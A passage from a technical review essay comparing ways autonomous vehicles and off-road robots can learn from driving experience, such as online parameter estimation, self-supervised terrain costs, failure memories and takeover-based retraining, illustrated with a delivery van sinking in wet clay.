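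*openpilot 0.11* explains that comma's safety checks only compare a number with a threshold, so comma now tests them only with values near it, which cut the time for those tests by 31%. Testing only near the limits would be risky for driving behaviour, which can go wrong in the middle of a range. comma also trains its driving model offline with deliberate errors in steering and delay compensation, which should make a small error in the learned delay less harmful.

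Sudden changes in terrain need separate tests, because an estimator that is accurate on both pavement and ice can still be wrong for several seconds after the vehicle moves from one to the other. To test this, Ward and colleagues had to modify their simulator, which normally kept the terrain constant throughout a run. A thorough tester would put the change in the middle of a bend or during hard braking, and would include patches that the vehicle crosses before the estimator can respond as well as longer ones.

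False sensor readings are the remaining worry. Qodo's *Testing Locationd Sensor Processing and Kalman Filter Stability in OpenPilot* reproduces tests that feed a recorded drive, with faults inserted, through openpilot's positioning software. If the gyroscope data is missing, the software should flag its sensors as faulty. After one gyroscope spike, the turning rate it computes should stay within 0.35 degrees per second of the original. According to a comment in the code, the software does not resist small accelerometer spikes as well as it resists gyroscope spikes. This matters for learning because the steering estimators take their input from the positioning software. The tests cannot show how the car would have driven, because the software's output does not affect the recorded drive.

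### A permitted value can still be wrong

A vehicle can pass all of these tests and still carry the wrong value onto the next road. comma met this problem with tyre stiffness. According to a comment in the paramsd code, the stiffness value can fall in wet conditions and then be too low on the next drive. comma had no way to detect this, so the program resets stiffness at the start of every drive, whereas torqued saves its values for the next trip. An engineer has to decide in advance whether each quantity mostly reflects lasting causes, such as tyre wear, or causes that may be gone by the next drive, such as rain.

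Too little variety in the data is harder to fix, because most good driving is gentle. If a car brakes gently, with a force of a tenth of its weight, the tyres respond in much the same way on asphalt and on ice, so the reading is consistent with any friction coefficient above 0.1. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that friction is only weakly observable until the tyre reaches its peak force, and that online estimates can drift during gentle driving.

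Recursive least squares can overreact after a run of uninformative readings. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) uses the term persistent excitation for data with enough information about every quantity, and warns of "estimator windup" without it. In the grip example, a reading with no information does not change the estimate, but step 2 still increases the uncertainty. After 40 such readings with γ = 0.9, the gain for the next informative reading is about 0.88 instead of 0.1. A single icy reading, whether real or false, would then lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.24. The paramsd program prevents this overreaction by feeding its current estimates back in as weak observations, which caps the uncertainty on long straight roads but adds no information about the car.

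A vehicle could actively gather the information. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) proposes varying the torque between wheels to learn the available friction while the car still follows the driver's input. Such probing should be limited. Berntorp, Quirynen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trajectory Tracking for Autonomous Vehicles on Varying Road Surfaces* that learning a complete tyre model would mean driving in the unstable region with a model that has not yet converged.

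Ojala instead estimates friction after the drive, at each point along the route, using only the recorded moments of high slip. In simulation, this method beat common online estimators. Because the processing is offline, the result supports sending data back from the vehicle more than it supports adjusting a few quantities within tested limits. The method produces a map of slippery places that other vehicles could use before they arrive.

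A single grip value doesn't record where the grip was poor. Several kilometres after the delivery vehicle sank in the clay, its grip estimate would be back to normal, and it would pull onto the next soaked verge as before. To avoid that verge, the vehicle has to associate poor grip with how wet clay looks from a distance, which means changing its terrain costs.

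## The case for learning which terrain to avoid from the vehicle's own experience

Researchers who build off-road robots doubt that any set of training data collected before release can cover enough terrain, so even thousands of pictures of clay may not keep the delivery vehicle off soaked clay. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *METAVerse*, point out that a vehicle's readings come only from ground it has driven over, so a model's predictions for other ground are highly uncertain. More data does not fully solve this, because two patches can have the same shape but differ in softness or grip. A model trained on both will tend to predict something in between, which is wrong for each.

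Terrain also changes after the training data is recorded. Sivaprakasam (2024), in *Online-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning with Visual Foundation Models for Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, describes a test site where tall grass has grown over some of the old dirt paths. Ruetz, Lawrance and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments*, tested an older forest model, trained offline, in woodland that had grown a lot since the recordings. The model had trouble with bushes that were missing from its training data.

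These researchers want the vehicle to connect an image of the verge with a record of how its wheels moved there, using no other data.

### From a jolt to a new cost map

The systems differ in detail, but most of them go through the same five steps.

1. Record the patch before reaching it. The wheels hide the ground at the moment of contact, so the image has to come from earlier. Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, pair each footstep of a four-legged robot with the latest image of that spot from before the foot landed, and reject images more than five seconds old.
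2. Measure the crossing. Depending on the system, this means slip, vibration, shock or energy use. *SALON* combines vibration in several directions with the movement of the vehicle's suspension.
3. Turn the measurement into a label, usually a number for how easy or rough the crossing was.
4. Update the model so that it predicts this label from the image of the patch.
5. Run the updated model on the ground ahead and rebuild the cost map from its predictions.

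For the third step, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, compare the commanded speed with the actual speed. Their system, Wild Visual Navigation (WVN), smooths the error and converts it to a score between 0 (impassable) and 1 (easy):

error = ½ × ((forward speed gap)² + (sideways speed gap)²)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (error − threshold)))

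Engineers set k and the threshold for each robot. Suppose k is 20 and the threshold is 0.2. If the software commands 1 metre per second and the delivery vehicle reaches 0.9 on firm gravel, the error is 0.005 and the score is 0.98. On the clay, where the vehicle moves at 0.05 metres per second, the error is about 0.45 and the score is 0.01.

The choice of measurement can matter as much as the learning. Hindel and colleagues trained their visual model on four kinds of label and compared the routes it produced for Spot, a four-legged robot, at one site. The estimated effort was 3.28 with their own learned score, 6.18 with traction, 6.53 with vibration and 7.98 with raw motor torque. Effort here stands for energy use, which their score tracks well, so the comparison favours it. An operator mainly worried about sinking might still do better using slip as the label.

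A label also depends on how fast the vehicle was driving. Gravel that is smooth at walking pace can be rough at 40 km/h. According to *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), most learned terrain maps give one value per place and ignore the robot's motion, so they can steer it towards flat ground but cannot show how it should adapt its speed. *SALON* avoids this by storing the speed with each roughness reading. It can then estimate how rough a patch would be at a given speed, or how fast the vehicle can go before the patch becomes too rough.

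Labels are also specific to the vehicle that made them. *FLINT* (2026) gives the example of a robot heavy enough to crush brush, which will label brush as traversable. A smaller robot that copies the label will get stuck. Hindel and colleagues found a real case in a forest, where Husky, a wheeled robot, drove over low branches with little effort, while Spot's legs got caught in them. After learning from this, Husky's planner preferred a short cut through sparse forest, while Spot's chose a detour on fine gravel. If the delivery company has vans of several weights, it could not safely share what one van learned about clay without adjusting it.

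### Ground the vehicle cannot try

A vehicle cannot safely learn about all terrain by crossing it. It can learn that gravel is rough by driving on it, but it should not learn about trees by driving into them. Sinking is an intermediate case, because the delivery vehicle survived it but could not continue driving.

WVN handles this cautiously. A person steers the robot over good ground, and the system scores everything in the image that the robot did not cross as zero. It also estimates how familiar each part of the image looks, to allow for uncertainty about untried ground. *SALON* criticises this approach as too cautious, because a person has to drive the robot over every kind of terrain it should later use.

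In SALON, a user instead clicks on a single tree in an earlier image. The system permanently stores that tree's visual features with a high roughness, and then heavily penalises similar-looking trees. For objects that nobody has marked, it treats a patch as deadly if the patch's features are far from every cluster in a precomputed set.

Sivaprakasam tested this detector on a short course obstructed by two tyres, a tarpaulin and a flattened sign. Over three trials, an offline-trained system needed five corrections without the detector and one with it. The detector is a useful safeguard, but it does not learn from the drive. It would probably not help with the clay either, because a soaked verge looks much like ordinary earth and would not be flagged as unfamiliar.

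Ruetz and colleagues take the most direct approach and let the robot crash. An operator drives it slowly into trees and bushes by remote control, and records a collision only when the robot physically cannot go further. This gives true examples of impassable ground, which most other systems lack. However, someone has to choose what to hit, and the method would be unacceptable for a van on a public road.

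### From LAGR to SALON

From 2004 to 2008 DARPA ran a programme called Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), in which several teams wrote software for the same model of robot. Frey and colleagues credit LAGR with the first demonstrations of off-road robots that learned during a mission. One LAGR system they describe used ground the robot had driven over as examples of terrain it could cross, and hits on its bumper as examples of terrain to avoid.

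In LAGR's trials, DARPA's testers ran each team's software several times over a course the team had not seen, and the software could keep what it had learned from one run to the next. This rewarded learning, but a faster second run is hard to interpret because the robot might have learned that tall grass is passable or simply stored a map showing a dead end on the left. Only a test on a different course with the same kinds of ground could distinguish between these explanations.

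WVN updated the approach with visual features from a large pre-trained network. After less than five minutes of training in the field, a four-legged robot navigated past obstacles in high grass, and in a park it followed a footpath that no one had labelled for 1.4 kilometres. But Ruetz and colleagues report that WVN's developers noted poor generalisation to nearby environments.

*Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023) addresses off-road driving at more than 10 metres per second, when a vehicle needs to judge ground over 50 metres away but laser readings at that distance are sparse. Once the vehicle gets closer, the system, ALTER, labels the ground from accurate short-range laser scans and trains the camera model to predict those labels from the earlier, more distant view. They tested it on recordings from wooded land in Pittsburgh and dry, grassy hills in California. After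 45 seconds of learning, its predictions were on average 43.4% better than those from laser scans alone and 164% better than those of visual models that did not adapt.

Those gains are in how far the vehicle can see. ALTER's labels come from the height, slope and smoothness of the ground, not from what happened when the vehicle drove over it. Anything at least a metre tall gets the highest traversal cost, while low, level, smooth ground gets a low one. A soaked clay verge is low, level and smooth, so ALTER would keep rating it as good ground however often the vehicle sank there.

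METAVerse does learn from what the vehicle feels, in the form of vertical shock. Seo and colleagues first train a general model offline on about three hours of driving with MAML, one of the baselines in Ward and colleagues' ice tests. During a drive, the system makes three small corrections to the weights, each of the form

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the error over the last 8 seconds

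MAML sets the starting weights so that, after such corrections, the model predicts the next 8 seconds well. This assumes that the ground is locally consistent. On recordings of unpaved tracks, the corrections cut the error from 0.071 to 0.011, but on grassland they cut it only from 0.196 to 0.177.

They then built a simulated course with three kinds of bump that were new to the model. The vehicle drove over all three, adapted, and then met the same bumps again. The adapted model rated the second bump as easier than the other two, which the vehicle steered round. Over five trials its average vertical acceleration was 1.43 metres per second squared, compared with 2.74 without adaptation, and the vehicle that did not adapt eventually rolled over. The result is clear but narrow, because the vehicle was tested on the same bumps it had learned from.

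*SALON* used a full-size all-terrain vehicle. Before the vehicle had driven on grass, its map could identify trees and trail but gave grass too high a penalty. Within ten seconds of the vehicle driving on grass, the map distinguished short grass from rough vegetation. The vehicle could correct its overcautious rating because grass was penalised but not forbidden, so the planner could still choose a route across it.

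The main trial was five laps of a figure-of-eight course. The safety driver intervened three times at the stricter roughness setting and four times at the looser one, two of them on the first lap in each case. A system that judged terrain by its shape needed 23 interventions. Sivaprakasam reports an earlier three-lap trial in which the share of time above the roughness limit fell from 45% to 37% and then 35%. The average speed also fell, from 4.3 to 3.8 metres per second. Slower driving is smoother on almost any ground, so the vehicle had probably learned how fast to drive at least as much as where to drive.

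### Forests, repeated updates and footsteps

Newer work gives robots harder tasks. Ruetz and colleagues worked in dense Australian forest, where a robot has to push through some plants and avoid others. Their tracked robot senses its surroundings with only a laser scanner. It divides the space around it into small cubes and learns which of them it can drive through. As an operator drives it and it collides with things, the robot retrains about every 40 seconds on a small onboard computer.

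The robot trained a working model from random weights in under eight minutes. The model scored 0.63 on a separate forest scene, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. The robot then drove itself round a loop, pushing through tall grass and a thick bramble bush while keeping clear of the trees.

In a second trial they sent the robot along two forest routes, with goals 20 and 40 metres away, and compared five systems. The model that had learned on board reached both goals without help, in 160 and 300 seconds. So did the best offline-trained model, in 270 and 350 seconds. Conventional software that treats every object as rigid failed on both routes. With only one reported time per system and route, the onboard model's faster times could easily be luck. The conventional software's failures are more convincing, because it got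 stuck on thin stems and did not reach the goal even with the operator's help.

Lee and colleagues studied continual learning in a wheeled robot, which gathered about ten minutes of data at each of five sites: an asphalt trail in a park, gravel by a river, sand, a bike path and thick forest. The model learned traction at one site after another. It adapted somewhat more slowly than a version that trained only on the newest data, but retained more of what it had learned. After the update on gravel, its predictions there were less accurate than the other version's, but by the end it had lost much less of its accuracy on the park's asphalt.

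The researchers then took the robot back to the park for three runs with each method. With their own method, it reached the goal and stayed off the grass every time. They counted staying off the grass as a success because the robot had never driven on it in training. But nobody checked whether the grass was dangerous, and grass beside a park trail is usually firm.

Hindel and colleagues tested at three sites some distance from where their robots had trained, so theirs is one of the better tests of whether what a robot learns in one place applies in another. At the first site, the routes for Spot had an average effort of 7.02, compared with 10.02 for routes that ignored terrain. They calculated effort by multiplying the distance on each terrain by the average motor current from the training runs there. The result would therefore not reflect whether a patch was unusually soft for its type.

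They also moved models between robots. Spot did worse with a model trained only on Husky's experience than with its own model (8.42 against 7.02 on the first site), but still better than with no terrain information.

The most recent of these studies also gives the most detail about the foot's contact with the ground. For every footstep, Bricarello and colleagues measure how far the foot slides, how much load it carries, how much sideways force the ground returns, how much energy the step takes and how quickly the load builds up at touchdown. Keeping these measurements separate makes a bad rating easier to diagnose, because a surface can score badly for being slippery or for being tiring to walk on. It also lets an engineer change how much each measurement counts without retraining.

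The robot's model had been trained only on data from a laboratory floor. The researchers then fed it a recording of 951 usable footsteps on artificial grass, textured foam and plain foam, roughly 300 on each. The system kept a set of old footsteps that covered the whole range of slip, which prevents thousands of ordinary steps from displacing the few slippery ones. It also rejected any update that worsened its predictions on older data by more than a small margin.

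Learning on each new surface reduced the prediction error there by only 1.7% on average, a small improvement for 300 footsteps. This is partly by design, because the system limits the size of each update. In a separate simulated trial, a model that had kept learning and one that had not each reached the goal in all five of its runs. The learning model took 2.8% of its steps on slippery ground, compared with 3.1% for the other.

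### What the tests checked

Few of these trials tested both whether the vehicle recognised the same danger in a new place and whether it still drove on safe ground that looked similar.

| Study | Where the test took place | Safe ground that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Forest and park, after a short demonstration in the field | High grass, which can look like an obstacle |
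| Chen and colleagues | Recordings from the two sites where it learned | Grass and trail, but judged by laser scan only |
| Seo and colleagues, bump test | The same three simulated bumps | One easier bump, already tried |
| *SALON* | Repeated laps of one course | Short grass, after driving on it |
| Ruetz and colleagues | A separate forest scene and two forest routes | Bushes and grass that the robot can push through |
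| Lee and colleagues | The first training site | None; avoiding untried grass counted as success |
| Hindel and colleagues | Three distant sites | Similar terrains that differ in effort |
| Bricarello and colleagues | Separate recordings of the same surfaces | The laboratory floor |

The forest study comes closest, because its score falls both when the model calls a tree passable and when it calls a passable bush a barrier. A robot could not score well by avoiding all vegetation. But the score combines the two errors into one number, so a reader cannot tell whether a model that scores 0.63 mostly treats barriers as passable or mostly treats passable terrain as a barrier. For the delivery company, the first error would sink the van and the second would leave it blocking the road.

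Repeated laps are the weakest evidence, for the same reason as in LAGR. SALON's vehicle stores visual features instead of places, so its improvement is probably more than memory of the route. But repeating the laps on the same grass, in the same light and at the same time of year, is an easy test. The distant sites used by Hindel and colleagues are a harder test, though the robots there were choosing between surfaces that took more or less energy to cross, and no choice risked getting stuck.

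In all of these studies, the robot had many readings from each surface, or several deliberate collisions, before anyone judged the result, and none of the studies started with a single incident of the robot sinking.

### Could a fixed model have done as well?

The strongest evidence for learning on the vehicle would be a trial in which a well-trained fixed model failed and the learner succeeded, but the fixed models in these studies often did nearly as well as the learners. Over the five laps in the SALON study, the safety driver intervened four times for Velociraptor, an offline-trained system that had used far more data. This was no more often than for SALON at its looser setting. Velociraptor was also slightly faster, though it took a poor route eight times, compared with twice for SALON. At Hindel and colleagues' first site, an off-the-shelf model that recognises terrain types in images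 produced routes with an effort of 7.21, only slightly above the 7.02 for the robot that had learned from experience.

Varied training data can also provide some of the benefits expected of online learning. Ruetz and colleagues trained one model offline on dense forest alone and tested it in an industrial yard. It scored 0.69, almost the same as the 0.70 of a model trained on the yard. The yard model scored only 0.05 in the forest. Training on difficult and varied terrain may therefore prepare a model for a good deal of easier terrain that it has not seen.

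Advocates of learning in the field can answer that somebody has to collect and label that data first. SALON reached its result with one click from a user and its own driving, and the forest robot learned from eight minutes of bumping into objects. They can also point to the woodland where plants grew after the recordings were made, since more careful original training could not have shown the model those plants.

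The main advantage of online learning is therefore that it saves time and labour, at least on the terrain researchers have tested. Ruetz and colleagues take much the same view of their own system. They expect hand-labelled training data to give the best performance for a long deployment in one area, but at a high initial cost. They see the need for learning on the spot in jobs such as fighting bushfires, where nobody has time to retrain a robot for each new location.

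## The case for storing past failures and reusing them while driving

A vehicle can store a record of a failure and use it to correct its plan when a later scene is similar enough. This doesn't require retraining the driving model, so the main weights stay as the developers tested them, and an engineer can undo a bad lesson by deleting its record.

Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *DriveVLA-M0* that current driving models repeat their mistakes because they have no way to link the present scene to similar past failures. Their system, released in August 2026, is a vision-language-action model. A network trained on images and text interprets the camera picture, and a second network, the action decoder, turns that interpretation into a path.

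### How DriveVLA-M0 stores and reuses a failure

The developers build the memory offline. They run the base model on recorded or synthetic scenes. In each scene it proposes a set of candidate paths, predicts how well each would do and picks one. A simulator then scores the chosen path:

score = no collision × on drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the drivable area brings the score to 0, and causing a collision at least halves it. If the score is below 0.5, the scene is stored in the memory as a failure. A vehicle that stops for no reason, with nothing near it, makes no progress but still scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. The memory therefore collects dangerous paths but leaves out most overcautious ones.

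Each record holds the internal features the action decoder used, the path a human driver took in that scene, and the simulator's score for every candidate path. It also holds two keys for retrieving the record, one for road layout and one for traffic. A separate image network produces the keys. The developers train one branch of it to draw the road from above and the other to draw the surrounding road users, so each key mainly carries the matching kind of information.

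On the road, the system computes both keys for the current camera image and compares them with the stored keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two keys point in the same direction. It first finds the nine records with the most similar road layout, then keeps the three with the most similar traffic. The traffic key alone works badly on empty roads. If no record has a similarity above 0.9, the vehicle follows the base model's path.

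If some records pass, the system starts test-time training, a brief adjustment of model weights before the model acts on the present scene. The original weights stay frozen while two small sets of added weights train for three steps each, one on the records matched by road layout and the other on those matched by traffic. The adjusted decoder then proposes and scores paths again. The system uses the road set's predictions to determine whether a path stays on the road, and the traffic set's predictions to determine whether it leads to a collision.

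The system resets the added weights for every scene, so bad corrections cannot build up and cause lasting forgetting. The reset also means that the tested version does not learn online. Its memory came from recordings, and nothing that happened during the test changed how it drove later. To learn online, the vehicle would have to add its own incidents to the memory.

### What the NAVSIM scores measure

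Xing and colleagues tested the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving. The planner sees one moment and plans the next four seconds. In the first version of the benchmark, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. The base model scored 91.0 out of 100 without memory, 92.3 with about 4,000 stored failures, and 94.1 with 10,000, some of them synthetic.

These gains are hard to interpret because a planner can score about 91 without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced another planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. The planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers. The gap between driving with and without cameras was much wider in closed-loop tests, where a vehicle's actions change what it meets next. In one test on the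 RealEngine simulator, the planner scored 72.3 without cameras and 88.2 with them.

DriveVLA-M0 scored 47.0 on Navhard, a harder set of scenes with reactive traffic and a second stage of simulated follow-up situations. The next best of the seven systems compared scored 45.3. DriveVLA-M0 also made the least progress of the seven, possibly because it was too cautious. Xing and colleagues give no Navhard score for the base model, so it is unclear whether the memory caused the higher score or the slow progress.

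The strongest evidence for reusing failures during driving comes from a comparison with an offline update. Xing and colleagues trained added weights in the action decoder on the same failures for ten epochs (full passes through the data), then froze them. This version scored 91.2, against 92.3 for test-time training. However, the offline version was trained only on failures, whereas a company would normally mix in ordinary driving. Test-time training can also help without a failure memory. *Centaur* (2025) adjusts a planner's weights to reduce its uncertainty about which way to go, and it scores 92.6 in Xing and colleagues' table, though with a different base model and more cameras.

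The added delay is modest. Searching 4,000 records takes 15 milliseconds, and the backward pass, which calculates the weight changes, takes 26. If 26 milliseconds covers a single step, the search and three steps take about 95 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.4 metres. Using one step instead of three lowers performance by at most 0.3 points. The team measured these times on a data-centre processor, and a car's computer could well be slower.

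### Setting the similarity threshold

The threshold sets how similar a past scene must be to the present one before the vehicle reuses its correction. The vehicle over-generalises if the threshold is too low, applying corrections from scenes that have little to do with the present one, and under-generalises if it is too high, ignoring relevant failures and repeating them. Xing and colleagues tried four values, using only the road-layout key.

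| Similarity threshold | Avoiding collisions | Staying on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 98.4 | 97.1 | 87.7 | 91.0 |
| 0.70 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| 0.90 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| 0.95 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.99 | 98.1 | 96.9 | 85.2 | 89.4 |

The result at 0.70 fits the explanation, since too many loosely related records make the driving worse than no memory at all, but the result at 0.99 does not. Xing and colleagues write that very few scenes trigger a correction at that setting. In all the others the vehicle should follow the base model's path, so the score should be close to 91.0, but it is 1.6 points lower. Either the few corrections lowered the score a lot or the "no memory" figure comes from a slightly different set-up. The comfort scores suggest a different set-up, because comfort is 97.6 without memory and 99.9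 at every threshold, even the one that changes almost nothing. The comparison between thresholds is therefore probably more reliable than the gain over the base model.

A threshold works only if the similarity measure ranks scenes in the right order. Suppose the delivery vehicle has stored the soaked verge where it sank. A dry verge on a similar bend has a similarity of 0.93 to that record, and a soaked verge beside a straighter road in the next village has 0.88. No threshold lets the vehicle use the dry verge and avoid the soaked one. At 0.85 it avoids both, at 0.90 it avoids the dry verge but sinks in the soaked one, and at 0.95 it avoids neither.

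### Scenes that look alike but differ in cause

Two scenes can look the same but go wrong for different reasons, which is an objection to any failure memory. Xing and colleagues agree that general visual similarity is a poor guide. They criticise earlier systems such as *MTRDrive* (2025), which finds past scenes with a general-purpose image encoder, because scenes with a similar overall meaning can differ in road layout or in where the other vehicles are. So they retrieve scenes by structure. Searching the memory with general image-and-language features scored 90.7, slightly worse than using no memory. Searching with the road-layout key scored 91.7, and using both keys scored 92.3.

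That is a good reply when the danger comes from the road layout or the position of other vehicles, but it doesn't help with the clay. The developers train the keys to reproduce drawings of roads and road users, and neither drawing shows whether the ground is wet. A soaked verge and a dry one on the same bend would therefore have almost the same keys. A third key for ground condition might solve this case, but someone would first have to know that ground condition was the cause.

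Research on language agents, which carry out tasks through text, suggests how much a mismatched record matters. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores tested corrections and offers them in later tasks. Records matched to the current situation raised scores by 18.5 and 8.2 points in two settings. When the researchers shuffled the records, pairing valid advice with the wrong decisions, scores fell by 1.1 and 0.9 points. A small average loss is tolerable in a text task, but one wrong correction on the road can cause a crash.

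*MemHarness* (2026) offers a way to test for this problem. It takes a situation where a stored lesson applies and changes one fact so that the lesson no longer applies. For the delivery vehicle, the test would keep the same verge, bend and lorry but make the ground firm. None of the NAVSIM tests includes such pairs.

### Finding out what the vehicle should have done

After a real incident, the vehicle lacks much of what a DriveVLA-M0 record contains. It has a recording of the path it took and of the wheels sinking, but no human driver's path through the same scene and no scores for the paths it did not take. NAVSIM's simulator could not supply those scores either, because its score has no term for soft ground. Pulling onto a verge scores well if the map counts the verge as drivable and counts as a failure otherwise, whether the ground is wet or dry.

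*SARAD* (2026) adds to its memory while driving. After a collision, it gives a language model the actions that led to the crash, asks for a safer alternative and stores the answer. The suggested action might also have failed.

The system in *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a different action could have prevented a crash before it stores the moment that led to it. It returns to a saved moment before the crash in a highway simulator and tries each available action, such as braking or changing lanes, under four versions of the traffic. An action counts as recoverable if the car can still avoid a collision in all four versions, and as dangerous if it cannot avoid one in at least two. The system stores the moment only if it finds actions of both kinds, because otherwise the choice of action made no clear difference.

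While driving, a language model first chooses an action without consulting the long-term memory. It reconsiders only if the best-matching record contains a different recommendation. In dense five-lane traffic, 83.3% of episodes ended without a collision when the stored advice came from tested alternatives, compared with 78.9% when it came from the model's own reflection.

Guo and colleagues also applied 30 records from the simulator to recorded traffic on real roads. On two of the three datasets, the system lowered the risk of its chosen actions slightly more with the memory than without it. On the third, which contained more extreme events, the memory prompted two lane changes and one decision to stop slowing down, and risk rose slightly. These look like small cases of over-generalisation, although the system used its memory only when it had already detected a risk.

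To use this method on the sinking, the delivery company would need a simulator that reproduces how soft the ground was a metre to the left, which is much harder than moving simulated cars around.

*EvoAD* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a planner learn from the scores its driving receives. After each round, the system stores the path it chose and its score, then tries the same scenes again. Its NAVSIM score rose from 90.6 in the first round to 92.6 in the second and 93.4 in the fifth. A vehicle on the road can't retry the same moment, so the more relevant test used memories from other scenes. The gain in that test was much smaller, with 18,000 stored experiences raising the second-round score from 92.09 to 92.44. Yang and colleagues suggest that takeovers, jerky motion or drifting out of lane could replace the simulator's score in real use, but they did not test this.

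### One crash in a highway simulator

Most of these results come from thousands of stored scenes, and a benchmark average barely reflects the effect of a single record. NAVSIM's main test set has about 12,000 scenes, so if one new record raised a scene's score from zero to perfect, the average would rise by less than 0.01 points.

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a single incident directly. Its system describes the traffic around the car as a grid of five rows and three columns, with a risk level from 0 to 3 in each cell. One layer of its memory stores whole grids with the action to take, and a second stores fragments, such as "danger in front" or "left side unsafe". After a lane-change crash, the system marks that side as unsafe for the risk pattern it encountered and adds a mirror image for the other side. After other crashes, a language model examines the moments before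 and after the collision and proposes a different action.

The team forced particular kinds of crash, let the system update its memory once, and then varied the number of lanes and traffic density. With whole grids alone, the update prevented 57% of repeat crashes. With fragments as well, it prevented all repeat crashes involving vehicles in front or behind and 97% of those involving vehicles to the side. An older system that stores experiences as text prevented about 30%.

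This is good evidence against under-generalisation, at least for crashes whose cause the grid can represent. It is weak evidence about over-generalisation, because Chen and colleagues report no matching test on safe scenes that resemble the crash. A car that stopped changing lanes would also have avoided its lane-change crashes. Their car averaged 16.9 metres per second in lighter traffic, so it kept moving, but it could still have passed up safe gaps. The simulator also gives the system the exact position and speed of every vehicle, whereas a real car has to estimate them.

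### Learning from takeovers

Another way to find the right action is to let someone else take control at the critical moment and record what they do. Hu, Huang and colleagues built SAGE around this idea (*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, August 2026). Unlike the memory systems above, SAGE retrains the driving model's weights on these recordings, so it loses the protection against forgetting that frozen weights provide.

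SAGE predicts what will happen over the next few moments and calculates a danger signal, which the authors call fear:

fear = β × predicted safety cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

An expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls as curiosity rises, where curiosity measures how poor the system's recent predictions have been. Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted cost is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, so fear is 0.4. On a familiar road with a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps driving. If its predictions get worse and the threshold drops to 0.3, the expert takes over. During retraining, the system imitates the expert more strongly where it estimates that the expert's action was better than its own.

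The expert can be a person, but in several tests it was software. In trials based on recorded Waymo scenes, the expert was a driving policy that the team had trained separately, and in the test where a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked truck, it was a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After training on 400 of the Waymo-based scenes, SAGE collided in 13.2% of 100 new scenes with deliberately dangerous traffic, compared with 43.8% for a standard reinforcement-learning method. This shows that what SAGE learned transferred to new scenes, but it learned from hundreds of scenes rather than one incident.

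Hu and colleagues also tested a small ground robot on four indoor courses, with 20 trials on each. It reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for a method that learns from human corrections. On a course where another vehicle kept crossing its path, the robot went through nine cycles of driving and retraining. The expert usually stopped abruptly when the other vehicle cut in, but the robot eventually learned to pass behind it. All nine cycles used the same task, so they show that practice improves a response, but not how much the robot had learned after the first takeover or whether it would still drive normally past a harmless vehicle.

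The delivery vehicle might not get even one useful takeover. Before the vehicle has sunk for the first time, a soaked verge looks like ordinary ground, so the danger signal would probably stay low and nobody would step in. The technician who arrives afterwards only tows the vehicle out. To give it an example to learn from, the company would have to send someone to drive it along the same road and pull over where the ground is firm.

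## How much a single incident can teach

The three views of learning on the road differ over how much a vehicle can conclude from one sinking. A vehicle that learns which terrain to avoid has to find the lesson itself, and the sinking fits at least five:

- Only that exact spot is dangerous, perhaps because someone once dug a trench there and filled it badly.
- Wet clay is dangerous.
- Any brown unpaved ground is dangerous.
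- Any wet unpaved ground is dangerous.
- The vehicle pulled over too fast, and any unpaved verge would have given way at that speed.

Each of these would account for the wheels going down where they did, but they have very different consequences for the next verge.

### From one bad case to its neighbours

An animal that falls ill after eating one berry has much the same problem. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, found that the chance of carrying a learned response over to a new case falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the two cases:

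chance of carrying over = e^(−k × distance)

With k = 0.5, the chance is 61% at a distance of 1, 37% at 2 and 14% at 4. Distance means how different the cases seem to the learner, which psychologists work out from the learner's responses.

Shepard also derived the curve by assuming that the learner takes the bad case to lie inside a region of bad cases, without knowing the region's size or position. Most of the regions that could contain that case also contain its close neighbours, but few extend to distant cases. According to Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, the result depends remarkably little on what the learner assumes about the region's size. *Universal Law Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports the law with 605,019 human judgments of natural images.

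Shepard and Kannappan's account of generalisation is less help to a vehicle than to an animal, because the distances a vehicle measures between situations may be wrong. They suppose that natural selection has shaped the space in which animals compare things to suit the kinds of thing they meet. A vehicle's visual features come from training on images, and after an incident on a soaked verge, they can place a dry verge closer to the incident than another soaked verge. Failure memories have the same weakness.

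A more general Bayesian method starts from a list of possible explanations, without needing distances, and gives each one a probability. Each explanation specifies which cases are dangerous. The chance that a new patch is dangerous is the total probability of the explanations under which it is dangerous. The off-road robots of Hindel, Lee and their colleagues do not use such a list, but the calculation shows what a careful learner could conclude from the same evidence.

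### The clay in numbers

Suppose the delivery vehicle had never left the asphalt before, so its earlier driving rules out none of the five explanations. Its engineers have to give each explanation a prior probability, meaning its probability before the incident. Say they choose 0.20 for the exact spot, 0.30 for wet clay, 0.15 for brown ground, 0.15 for wet ground and 0.20 for speed. Suppose the vehicle sinks 80% of the time on ground that is dangerous, and never anywhere else.

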